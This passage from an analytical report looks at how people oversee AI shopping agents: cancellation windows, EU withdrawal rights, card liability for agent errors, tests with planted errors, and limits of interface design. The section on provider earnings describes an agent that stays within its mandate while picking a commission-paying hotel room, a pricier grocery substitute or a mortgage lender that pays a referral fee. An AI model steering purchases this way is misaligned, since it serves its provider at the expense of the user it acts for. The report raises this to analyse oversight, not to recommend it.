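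People will probably respond to a prompt more often than to a cancellation notice, because ignoring the prompt means no groceries, while the notice looks like every other order confirmation. This hardly matters for groceries. Even if the user never reads a notice, the average loss is $3.00, and a prompt does better only if the user answers it more than 91% of the time. Unread notices are a bigger concern for expensive purchases.

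The timing of the window also affects s. Amazon's 24 hours start with the order, so if a price drop triggers an order during a long flight, the shopper may have only a few hours left to cancel it. The app could send a second notice before the window closes if the user hasn't opened the first. For a purchase where E is larger than M, it could cancel the order if the user has opened neither notice. The window then works like a prompt, except that the seller holds the product while the user decides.

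### Where undo fails

The non-refundable room is the clearest failure, but users can sometimes avoid it by paying for a refundable one. Suppose an approval prompt catches half of the wrong bookings, and the user would notice 80% of the rest before the free cancellation period ends, perhaps when arranging the train. At the assumed 5% error rate, refundability then saves another $8 on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $400). A refundable room is therefore worth up to $8 more, or more than that if the user's own plans might change.

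Returning goods can also be too expensive. Suppose an agent buys $18 trousers in the wrong size. With a $5 return fee and 20 minutes of packing and posting, the return costs $11.67, so the user recovers only $6.33. For a $10 product, the return would cost more than the refund. In the rule for asking, L should therefore be the price or the cost of returning the product, whichever is lower. Setting L to zero because the shop accepts returns would make the agent ask too rarely. Fish and milk are a different problem because the shop can't resell them.

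Cancelling a booking doesn't take back personal data. If the agent has given the hotel a passport number, the hotel still has it after the refund. According to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026), a group of banks is concerned about agents that request customers' card details and enter them directly into websites. The user can replace a card, but can't easily replace a home address or date of birth. An agent should therefore need permission before it sends such data, even when it is only filling in a form.

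Finally, an undo button doesn't help if the user notices a mistake only after the cancellation deadline. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend, the user may not find out until they arrive. The agent could add the booking to the user's calendar immediately, where they could see that it doesn't match the date of the friend's wedding it was meant for, and send a reminder before free cancellation ends.

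### The EU right of withdrawal

Consumers in the European Union can undo many online purchases without the seller's agreement. Article 9 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) lets them withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The period runs from the day they receive the goods or, for most services, the day they make the contract.

The seller must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days of learning about the withdrawal, but may wait until the goods come back or the buyer proves that they have sent them. Under Article 14, buyers pay for the return unless the seller has agreed to pay or failed to inform them of this cost. They must also compensate the seller for any loss of value caused by using the product more than needed to examine it.

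For someone who shops through an agent, the main advantage of the right of withdrawal is that they don't have to give a reason, so they don't need to prove what they asked for or whether the agent, the shop or their own instruction was at fault. The right also lasts much longer than Amazon's 24 hours and starts when the user can see the product.

However, Article 16 excludes much of the two example purchases from the right of withdrawal. It exempts accommodation booked for specific dates, so the hotel guest has no such right even if the stay is months away. It also exempts goods that spoil or expire quickly, such as the fish and milk, as well as products made to the buyer's specifications and sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened. The user could in principle return the pasta or the washing powder. However, Article 3 exempts food and other household consumables that a trader delivers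 on frequent and regular rounds, which may cover some standing orders. The right of withdrawal normally applies to headphones bought at a target price.

Since 19 June 2026, sellers have also had to make withdrawal possible online. Article 11a, which Directive (EU) 2023/2673 added, requires a withdrawal function for contracts that consumers make through an online interface:

1. The seller displays a prominent function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or with equally clear words, for the whole withdrawal period.
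2. The consumer enters or confirms their name, the contract in question, and where the seller should send the confirmation.
3. The consumer submits the statement with a second function, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or similar.
4. The seller promptly sends an acknowledgement with the content, date and time of the statement.

The withdrawal function makes the right to withdraw easier to use but doesn't extend it to hotel rooms or fresh fish. The seller must provide the function, but someone who buys inside a chat may never visit the seller's website. A purchasing agent should therefore show the withdrawal deadline in its order history and link to the function. It could also fill in the form, but the user should press the final button, because the agent could misidentify the order and withdraw from the wrong purchase.

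US federal law has no comparable general right for online purchases, so a shopper there usually depends on the shop's return policy.

### Who pays when an authorized agent is wrong

If the user can't cancel or return a purchase, US payment rules protect them mainly when the transaction was unauthorized. In that case, the rules typically limit the user's loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, provided they notify the bank properly, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. Card networks often waive these amounts.

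Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorized use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A user who connects a card to an agent and asks it to book a room has given it authority. If the agent books the wrong weekend, the bank can argue that the user authorized the payment, even though the dates were wrong. A purchase like Fowler's eggs is harder to classify, because he had given the agent access to his accounts but hadn't asked it to buy anything.

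The rules on billing errors don't clearly help either. They cover goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, for example, but the hotel has provided exactly the room the agent booked, and the bank hasn't made a mistake either.

The law is unclear on who pays for an AI agent's mistakes, though some consumer advice treats the question as settled. "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility," Aaron Painter, head of the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger. Painter's company benefits from demand for stricter identity checks, and KSL reports only that banks say such charges "may" fall on the customer. Shops also have reasons to hold the customer responsible, as Target does. A user should expect to pay for the agent's mistakes unless a contract says otherwise.

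Shops also risk losing money when a cardholder disputes a charge as unauthorized. The card issuer usually reimburses the cardholder first. It can then pass the loss to the shop's bank, and ultimately to the shop, unless the shop can prove that the cardholder authorized the payment. Mondaq warns that shops are likely to use their fraud controls to block agents' purchases if there is no accepted form of proof for them. Signed mandates could supply that proof.

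### American Express's cover for agent errors

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's mistake. Under the company's terms in *The next generation of commerce*, it would cover the full amount and other reasonable costs if a purchase differs from the intent the cardholder confirmed. The cover would apply only to US credit cards issued by American Express and to agents registered with it. The agent must have sent the company the confirmed intent, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase if possible.

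The terms allow American Express to reject claims about wishes it can't verify, such as the "best" room or a "really nice" one. Here is how they would probably apply to the hotel booking:

| What went wrong | US rules on unauthorized credit card use | American Express's planned cover |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the account and books a room | The cardholder pays at most $50 | Not designed for this |
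| The agent books 20 November instead of 13 November | The bank may treat the payment as authorized | Covered, if the confirmed intent includes the date |
| The user enters the wrong weekend, and the agent follows it | The bank may treat the payment as authorized | Not covered as a deviation, since the booking matches the intent |
| The agent books a dull room for someone who wanted a "really nice" one | The bank may treat the payment as authorized | The company may reject the claim |

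The cover would therefore give users a financial reason to write precise mandates. A claims handler can check an instruction like "non-refundable only if every refundable room costs more than $400" against the hotel's prices. But if the agent misunderstands a request and the user confirms the misunderstanding, the purchase matches the recorded intent. The confirmation screen then affects whether the user catches the mistake and whether they can claim for it afterwards.

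The cover would be worth little for the groceries. If a user's time is worth $20 an hour, a 12-minute claim takes $4 of it, which is as much as a wrong $4 product is worth.

Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. But on its own page, American Express introduced the cover with the words "in the future" and said the specifications for registering agents were still under development. It also reserves the right to change the terms. Until the company publishes a list of registered agents and the full conditions, a user can't rely on the cover for a $400 booking.

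### The banks' proposals

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They warned that purchases by agents could increase fraud and disputes, and that customers don't know whom to turn to when something goes wrong. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes them as criticizing the "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and dispute processes that leave out some of the parties involved.

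In the hotel example, a card dispute involves the cardholder, the two banks and the hotel. If the agent's software confused the dates, the company that could explain the mistake and prevent another isn't part of the process.

InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that the banks want dispute procedures to include every party and liability to depend on where the risk or error arose. On that principle, the agent's provider would pay if the agent confused the dates, and the hotel would pay if it wrongly described the room as refundable. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that, to establish who made the mistake, the banks call for an auditable record of the customer's request, the authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment.

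The proposal would also suit the banks, since card issuers usually reimburse customers first and would gain if they could recover the money from technology companies. But a provider that pays for its agent's mistakes has a stronger reason to prevent them, so the banks' interest doesn't make the proposal unreasonable. According to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*, the principles are voluntary and have no timetable, and a further paper on putting them into practice is still to come. Sellers are waiting for rules too. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, finds that most are preparing for agents but far fewer feel they have the standards or guidance they need.

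Users can protect themselves better by choosing the payment method. According to Reuters, the banks warn that agents may steer users towards methods with weaker protection, so the mandate should name the card. ConsumerAffairs relays the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to pay by credit card, while Painter recommends a separate account with a limited balance. The separate account works for groceries because it caps the loss, but it would have to hold the full $400 for the hotel, so a credit card makes more sense there. ConsumerAffairs also advises keeping a record of the instructions, spending limits and approvals, which an agent can save automatically with each order.

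### Revoking the agent's access

Disconnecting the agent stops future purchases only if the user removes every permission it has. Deleting the app may leave a card number stored with a shop, and an automatic purchase request at Amazon can remain active for months. A merchant can also hold a separate permission to charge the user. In Amazon Pay, for example, the user has to sign in and cancel each merchant's authorization, according to its *Merchant agreements frequently asked questions (FAQ)*.

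A user who disconnects a misbehaving agent but doesn't tell the bank may have a weaker claim if the agent makes another payment from a US bank account. Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to the account, unless the consumer has notified the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The rule was written for people, and how it applies to software isn't settled.

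American Express plans to let cardholders manage spending controls and active purchase intents in its app, which would put some of these permissions in one place. A purchasing agent's "disconnect" screen could list the rest, including stored cards, merchant authorizations, scheduled purchases and orders already on their way. Revoking access doesn't cancel those orders, so the screen needs to show a cancel button and a cancellation deadline for each one.

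## Testing whether the oversight works

Most of the calculations so far use a guess that users catch half of an agent's wrong purchases. A designer can measure this rate by planting known errors among good orders and counting how many of the errors users catch.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

Testers should define a wrong purchase before the test starts, because it is tempting to excuse an error afterwards if everyone missed it. In the grocery order, an item is wrong if it breaks the mandate, for example if it is the wrong size, costs over 15% more per unit than the product it replaces, or lacks evidence that it is nut-free. In the hotel booking, testers check the dates, room type, total and refund terms.

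Some cases will remain debatable, like the slightly more expensive hotel with better transport in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Two people can separately classify each planted error, using only the mandate, and drop any they disagree on. They should also check the orders meant to be good, because a live agent makes its own mistakes, and a participant who refuses one of these would otherwise count as refusing a good purchase.

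### Planting errors at a realistic rate

The Cumulative Consent Ledger study used far more bad requests than a shopper would see, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that later studies vary how often violations occur.

The error rates assumed for the groceries give 0.75 wrong items per basket, so a ten-week trial would plant seven or eight errors per household. If users miss about half of them, measuring the unsafe approval rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors, and measuring it to within 5 takes 400. Just over 50 households would supply 400 errors, but the trial would need more in practice because some households are more careful than others, so results from the same household tend to be similar.

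Testers can give each of 200 participants weeks of grocery orders to approve, then a single hotel booking, with the wrong weekend in half of the bookings. Participants who see only one booking can't learn how often bookings are wrong, so the testers can use a 50% error rate without revealing it. At a 5% error rate, they would need 2,000 bookings to get 100 wrong ones. The test also shows whether the habit of approving groceries carries over to a $400 purchase.

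The test errors should resemble those in the agent's own logs. An obvious error, such as a television in the grocery basket, would make any screen look effective because users would notice it even if the design were poor. Some errors should also be hard to see, like the filter that hid 14 rooms.

### Giving habits time to form

The students in Vance and colleagues' study saw about 75 permission screens in three weeks. A household that reviews one basket a week would need almost a year and a half to see as many. Testers can speed this up by simulating several weekly orders a day, but then participants' attention doesn't have a week to recover between reviews. Simulated orders are therefore better for testing single-item prompts, while basket reviews are better tested in real time. In either case, testers should randomize when each error appears so they can compare the same people's early and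 late performance.

### Choosing the comparison groups

The test needs at least three randomly assigned groups. One uses the agent with the new oversight, one uses the same agent without any oversight, and one shops by hand. The group without oversight shows what the oversight adds, and the group shopping by hand shows whether using the agent is worthwhile at all. A fourth group, using the agent with a conventional prompt, would show whether the new oversight works better than an ordinary prompt.

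Participants' expectations can distort the comparison. In *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, Kosch and colleagues told people solving word puzzles that an adaptive AI was supporting them, although there was no AI. People who believed this expected to do better, and they still held that expectation after finishing the puzzles. In *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue that a comparison group rules out such effects only if it expects as much improvement as the group getting the treatment. Testers should therefore describe every version in the same neutral words, rather than introducing one as "the new safety screen".

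### Treating participants fairly

Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their true scores. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, object to the deception and the lack of informed consent. The same objection would apply to a company that secretly planted errors in its customers' orders.

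In a fairer test, the testers tell participants in advance that some orders contain deliberate errors, but not which ones or how many. The checkout is a copy that can't charge anyone or send an order to a shop. To motivate participants, the testers can offer them a $40 bonus on top of their fixed pay, and deduct $4 for each wrong item they approve and $3 for each good one they refuse. Afterwards, the testers show participants the errors and let them withdraw their data. If the trial delivers real groceries, software has to remove every planted error before the order goes out, especially any product containing nuts.

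The warning makes people more alert than ordinary shoppers, so the test will probably overstate how many errors users catch at home.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Wrong purchases approved, divided by all wrong purchases shown | Falls to zero if users refuse everything |
| Approval of good purchases | Good purchases approved, divided by all good purchases shown | Reaches 100% if users approve everything |
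| Time to detection | Time from when an error first appears on the screen until the user reports it | Looks short if users find only the obvious errors |
| Money lost | Cost of wrong purchases after refunds, plus the cost of refusing good ones | Depends heavily on a few expensive errors |
| User minutes | All the user's time, including writing the mandate and returning goods | Falls when users stop reading |
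| Workload | How demanding users find the task | Also falls when users stop reading |
| Calibration of confidence | How well users' certainty matches their accuracy | Can be good even if users are unsure and often wrong |

Errors that users never find have no detection time, and leaving them out makes detection seem faster than it is on a poor interface. Testers should report how many errors users found before payment, how many they found after payment but before the cancellation deadline, and how many they never found.

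Hossain and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six ratings such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Higher scores mean a more demanding task, and the average was 27 for the conventional prompt and 43 for the ledger. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average of (q − o)², where q is the user's stated probability of being right and o is 1 if they were right and 0 if they weren't. Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.25. The average fell from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the ledger. Calibration needs its own measure because an interface can make people more confident when they miss an error, as one of the redesigned traces did.

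Overall accuracy depends on how many errors the testers plant, as well as on the first two measures. With half of the requests bad, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the ledger and 68.3% with the conventional prompt. If only 5% of requests were bad and people refused the same shares of good and bad requests as before, accuracy would be 85.3% with the ledger and 89.3% with the conventional prompt. Someone who approved every request without looking would then be right 95% of the time.

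### Separating good judgement from caution

Suppose a screen frightens people into refusing 90% of all purchases at random. Its unsafe approval rate is 10%, lower than the ledger's 24%, but these users can't tell a good purchase from a bad one. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures that ability separately from users' general readiness to refuse.

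The method assumes that every request arouses some suspicion in the user. Bad requests arouse more on average, but suspicion of good and bad requests follows overlapping normal distributions with the same spread. The user refuses whenever suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, usually written d′ and unrelated to the d in the rule for asking, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a user with a sensitivity of zero is guessing.

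Let H be the share of bad requests that people refuse and F the share of good ones they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. In a spreadsheet, it is NORM.S.INV. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A threshold of zero lies halfway between the two averages. The user leans towards approving if the threshold is positive and towards refusing if it is negative.

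With the conventional prompt, people approved 66 of 120 bad requests and 110 of 120 good ones. They therefore refused 54 bad requests (H = 0.450) and 10 good ones (F = 0.083). Since z(0.450) = −0.13 and z(0.083) = −1.38, sensitivity is −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26 before rounding. The threshold is (0.13 + 1.38) / 2, or about 0.75. The same steps give the other rows:

| Interface | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Sensitivity | Threshold |
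|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent Ledger | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With the ledger, people were better at telling good requests from bad ones and also more willing to refuse. If users of the conventional prompt had refused as many good requests as ledger users did, but had been no better at telling good from bad, they would have approved about 43% of the bad requests instead of 55%. Caution therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and better judgement for about 19.

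These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity from the conventional prompt to the ledger runs from just below zero to about 1.06, assuming all 240 decisions per interface were independent. Each person made 12 decisions, so they weren't independent, and the true uncertainty is larger. The difference of 0.17 between the log and the ledger could easily be chance.

More caution isn't always better, because the best threshold depends on the purchase. With p, L and R as before (the chance that the purchase is wrong, the loss if it is, and the cost of refusing a good one), the cheapest threshold is

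ln[(1 − p) × R / (p × L)] / sensitivity

For the hotel, with p = 0.05, L = $400 and R = $40, a user with the ledger's sensitivity of 1.77 should set the threshold at 0.36. They would then catch 70% of wrong bookings and refuse 11% of good ones. For a grocery substitute, with p = 0.10, L = $4 and R = $3, the threshold should be 1.08, and the user would catch 42% of wrong substitutes and refuse 2.5% of good ones. The resulting unsafe approval rate of 58% would be the best result that users with this sensitivity could achieve for these substitutes, even though it would look alarming in a report.

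### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

People can feel in control of something they barely influence, so asking users whether they feel in control is no substitute for planting errors to see whether they catch them, though it is much easier. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked while others behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. Shoppers who do the same may not complain about a useless control, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the control works.

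The effect Vaccaro and colleagues found was about one point on a seven-point satisfaction scale, according to Hsu and colleagues. In Hsu and colleagues' own experiment, 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a fake slider that showed random selections, or no slider. Satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 points on the same scale between any two groups. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users, using a design closer to the original, also found little effect. The results may differ because Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time, so even a broken slider was useful for bringing up new posts.

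Ratings of control are no better a test, even though the effect is smaller. Using the working slider multiplied the odds of a high control rating by about 1.3, and using the fake one multiplied them by about 1.5. The plausible ranges for these two figures overlap almost entirely, so the ratings couldn't be used to tell a working slider from a fake one.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. This finding may not apply to shopping agents. A lottery player knows that one ticket is as good as another, but a shopper can't easily see whether a "prioritize quality" slider affects the agent's search.

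Even a little real control can win people over. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' rankings on a maths test, from 0 to 100. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own predictions or a statistical model's, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 points on average.

| Condition | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
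|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 32% | 47% |
| Could change 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | – |
| Could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| By up to 5 points | – | 71% |
| By up to 2 points | – | 68% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust it by two points as when they could adjust it by ten, even though two points can do little to reduce a typical error of 17.5. In a third study, people who could adjust the model by up to ten points were about as satisfied as those who could change it freely. When they chose a method for a second round, those who picked the limited adjustment were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5 for people who relied on their own predictions.

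Later experiments confirm that people are more likely to choose a model they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 73.9% of participants chose an adjustable model and 51.1% chose one they couldn't adjust. Revealing how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9% against 60.2%). *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* replicated the effect when people could change the algorithm's results, but found a much smaller effect when they could influence its inputs. A mandate is an input, while an edit button on the basket changes the result, so users may value the button more, even where a spending limit in the mandate prevents larger losses.

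Dietvorst and colleagues recommend letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's output to get them to use it. This made sense for their task because the model predicted better than the participants did. The designer of a purchasing agent doesn't know whether the agent chooses better than its users until a test compares it with shopping by hand. A button for changing the breakfast option might make people more willing to accept a hotel booking, but it wouldn't help them notice that the booking is for the wrong weekend.

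Interviewers can still find problems if they ask about facts. Hsu and colleagues suggest asking people why they use a setting or how they think it works, and comparing their answers with what the setting does. For a purchasing agent, a good question is "What happens if you press Stop after the hotel has charged your card?" Users who expect a refund have misunderstood the button, even if they feel in control.

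### Is the grocery agent worth using?

A net-benefit calculation puts the results of the test into dollars. For each way of shopping, the cost per order is

cost = minutes × value of a minute + loss from wrong items + cost of good items refused

The example below keeps the earlier assumptions about the groceries and the 90-second basket review, including that users refuse 2% of good substitutes and that each refusal costs $3. It spreads the 15 minutes spent writing the mandate over ten orders. It also assumes that people shopping by hand get one item wrong every five weeks.

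| Per order | By hand | Agent, no oversight | Agent, basket review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's time | $8.33 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Wrong items | $0.80 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Good items refused | – | – | $0.27 |
| Total cost | $9.13 | $3.50 | $3.27 |
| Saving compared with shopping by hand | – | $5.63 | $5.86 |
| Total cost if the agent makes three times as many errors | $9.13 | $9.50 | $7.21 |

Using the agent without the basket review saves $5.63 per order compared with shopping by hand, and adding the review saves another 23 cents. If a test compared the agent with the review only to shopping by hand, the review would appear to save the full $5.86. If the agent made three times as many errors, the review would add $2.29 per order, and the agent would be worth using only with the review.

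Measuring a 23-cent difference directly would be impractical. The number of wrong items varies so much from week to week that a trial would need nearly 3,000 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It is easier to measure the share of planted errors that users catch, the share of good items they refuse and the time they take, and then calculate the benefit from these.

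The calculation leaves out harm that isn't reflected in a $4 price. If someone in the household has a nut allergy, the testers should report failures to catch nuts separately rather than offset them with savings on pasta.

### Signs that oversight is failing

Once the agent is in use, these patterns are more informative than a high approval rate:

- Users approve a basket in five seconds when reading the list of changes takes thirty.
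- They spend no longer on orders with planted errors than on good ones.
- The same users catch fewer planted errors in their third month than in their first.
- After a redesign, refusals of good and bad purchases rise together and sensitivity stays flat.
- Returns and complaints show errors that were visible on the approval screen.
- Nobody opens the cancellation terms before paying for non-refundable rooms.
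- Users choose "always allow" or raise their spending limits soon after a run of prompts.
- They are as confident about the wrong purchases they approved as about the right ones.
- Cancellations arrive mostly after the deadline.

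## What interface design cannot give the user

A test with planted errors measures how well users catch mistakes that reach the screen, but some losses never reach it. A user can't notice a cheaper room on a website that shut the agent out, or a commission that led the agent to prefer one suitable room to another. Better design reduces some of these losses, but each has a part that the interface can't touch:

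| Limit | What better design can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden options | Show the filters used and the sites the agent couldn't open | The user can't judge an offer the agent never loaded |
| Steering | Show cheaper alternatives and any commission | The company that designs the screen may be the one earning the commission |
| Attention | Put the riskiest orders first and group the routine ones | The user has the same number of minutes however many orders arrive |
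| Access | Warn about blocked shops before the search starts | The seller decides which agents to admit |

### Options the user never sees

In the hotel example, the approval screen could mention the 14 missing rooms because the software had recorded the filter that hid them. But the software has no record of what was on a website it couldn't open. According to etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026), Forrester analyst Emily Pfeiffer warns that people who browse, compare or buy through an agent don't see every available option, because the agent can't access some sites.

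Suppose five websites sell rooms in the city, the agent can open three of them, and each of the five is equally likely to have the cheapest suitable room. In two cases out of five, that room is on a site the agent never opens. If it is $25 cheaper on average than the one the agent books, the user loses an average of $10 per booking. A prompt that catches half of the wrong bookings prevents a loss of the same size, but no approval prompt reduces this one, because the chance of catching the problem (d in the rule for asking) is zero.

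A list of the sites the agent couldn't open would help. Searching the two missing sites by hand for five minutes costs $1.67 of the user's time and could recover the $10. But the user is then doing part of the shopping again, and the list can only include sites the agent knew about.

An agent can also pass over a good product it has loaded. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had several language models shop in a mock online store while they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product on the page changed how often the models chose it, and different models favoured different positions. When a seller's AI agent made small changes to a product description, the product could gain a substantial share of the purchases. A user who watches one purchase sees the products in only one order, so they can't tell whether the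 agent would have chosen differently if the page had looked different.

### When the provider earns from the choice

The National Law Review gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for the best mortgage. The agent applies to a lender with a higher rate because that lender pays the agent's provider a referral fee.

Providers of shopping agents are building similar sources of income. Meta expects a small commission on purchases made through Muse, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Meta also discloses that people's use of Muse can influence the ads they see. Retailers' own assistants have the same conflict of interest. Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply* reports that Sparky and Alexa for Shopping now carry ads and that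 Instacart is testing sponsored products in its assistant.

Suppose two hotel rooms meet every condition in the mandate. One costs $380 and earns the provider nothing, while the other costs $395 and earns the provider $12. If the agent books the second, the dates are right, the price is under $400, and neither the user nor an automated reviewer finds an error. In the grocery order, the mandate allows substitutes that cost up to 15% more than the original item. An agent that always used the full allowance would spend an extra $0.60 each time it replaced a $4 item. With five substitutes a week, that would add $156 a year without breaking a limit.

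Companies say that their assistants increase sales. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites Mastercard's claim that its assistant, Shopping Muse (unrelated to Meta's agent), turns 15% to 20% more browsing into purchases than ordinary search does. Digiday reports that Target found people who use its assistant buy at about twice the rate of other shoppers. These figures don't prove that the assistants steer anyone, because a better search tool would also raise sales, and people who open an assistant may already be more inclined to buy.

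Providers can also save money by running a cheaper model that serves the user less well. In Visa's benchmark, the five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their runs and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of one provider switching models, but a user who had placed only a few orders would be unlikely to notice a switch.

An approval screen could show the $380 room next to the $395 one, along with the $12 commission. But the provider decides what the screen shows and would lose $12 whenever the user took the cheaper room.

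### More orders, same attention

Reviewing a grocery basket takes 90 seconds, so a user who sets aside six minutes a week can review four orders of that size. If the household adds agents for clothes, gifts and household supplies and receives 20 orders a week, reviewing them all takes 30 minutes, which is longer than doing the weekly grocery shop by hand. A user who still spends six minutes reviews one order in five. If they catch half of the errors in the orders they review, they catch 10% of all errors, down from 50% when they could review every order.

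Sorting the orders helps because some orders cost much more than others. Suppose one of the 20 orders is the $400 hotel booking and the others cost $20 each. Four randomly chosen orders would cover 20% of the spending on average, while the hotel and three others cover 59%.

Several agents can also make mistakes together that none of them would make alone. If a meal-planning agent and a grocery agent both order chicken, each stays within its mandate and the household has twice as much chicken as it needs. Five agents with a $110 limit each can spend $550 between them. A shared order history and a running total would catch both problems, but competing providers would have to agree to exchange that data.

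### Sellers decide which agents get in

A user's authorization of an agent doesn't oblige a seller to deal with it. NDTV Profit reports that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. According to Digiday, United Airlines bars outside agents from booking flights, saying that automated actions could breach aviation and transport regulations.

The user may learn about an obstacle only after a long wait. Maia Bittner, a manager at the fintech company Imprint, asked Muse to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone. About 17 hours later, Muse told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error and suggested that she order from Amazon herself, etailment reports.

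Some blocks are unintentional, and better technology can remove them. According to Engadget, websites that have signed up with the internet company Cloudflare since September 2026 block agents by default on pages with ads. Some owners may never have considered the setting. Cloudflare also offers a secure way for agents to identify themselves, so a shop can admit the ones it wants.

Amazon deliberately blocks Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its retail site. The company told reporters that outside agents should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). It also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, Search Engine Journal reports. These security concerns are reasonable, but Amazon also has a commercial motive. UA.News reports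 that advertising brings in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of Amazon's revenue, and that an agent could take shoppers past the ads.

The block happened despite a court ruling in favour of another agent. In 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that shops in the user's Amazon account. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but a higher court suspended the order before it took effect. The appeals court then cancelled the order in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (*Amazon v. Perplexity*, 2026). It found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law, because the agent is "a tool, not a person" and it is the user who accesses Amazon's servers, as Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also said the order "would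 impair consumer choice".

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, and ten days later Amazon started blocking Muse. The ruling doesn't require shops to serve agents, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its conditions of use, which are a contract with the shopper, not with Meta. A shopper who sends an agent to a shop that prohibits agents may therefore be breaking their agreement with that shop, and the interface should warn them before the search.

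Amazon and Meta have since discussed lifting the block. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, identifies ads and search as the key issues. An agreement would give Muse's users more options, but one that required Muse to show Amazon's ads would also make steering more likely.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Building on Bainbridge's irony of automation, Mitchell and colleagues argue that delegating a task weakens people's ability to oversee it. People maintain the knowledge and critical thinking that oversight requires by doing the task themselves, so they lose that practice when they delegate. They are then least prepared for the rare, difficult errors that remain as agents improve.

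The argument draws on decades of research into automation, but its evidence on AI is newer and indirect. Much of that evidence comes from programmers' own accounts and from studies of tasks such as essay writing, and none of it measures shoppers. The argument also applies less to booking the hotel than to buying the weekly groceries, because someone who books two hotels a year had little practice to lose.

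Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that users need attention and judgement to use them.

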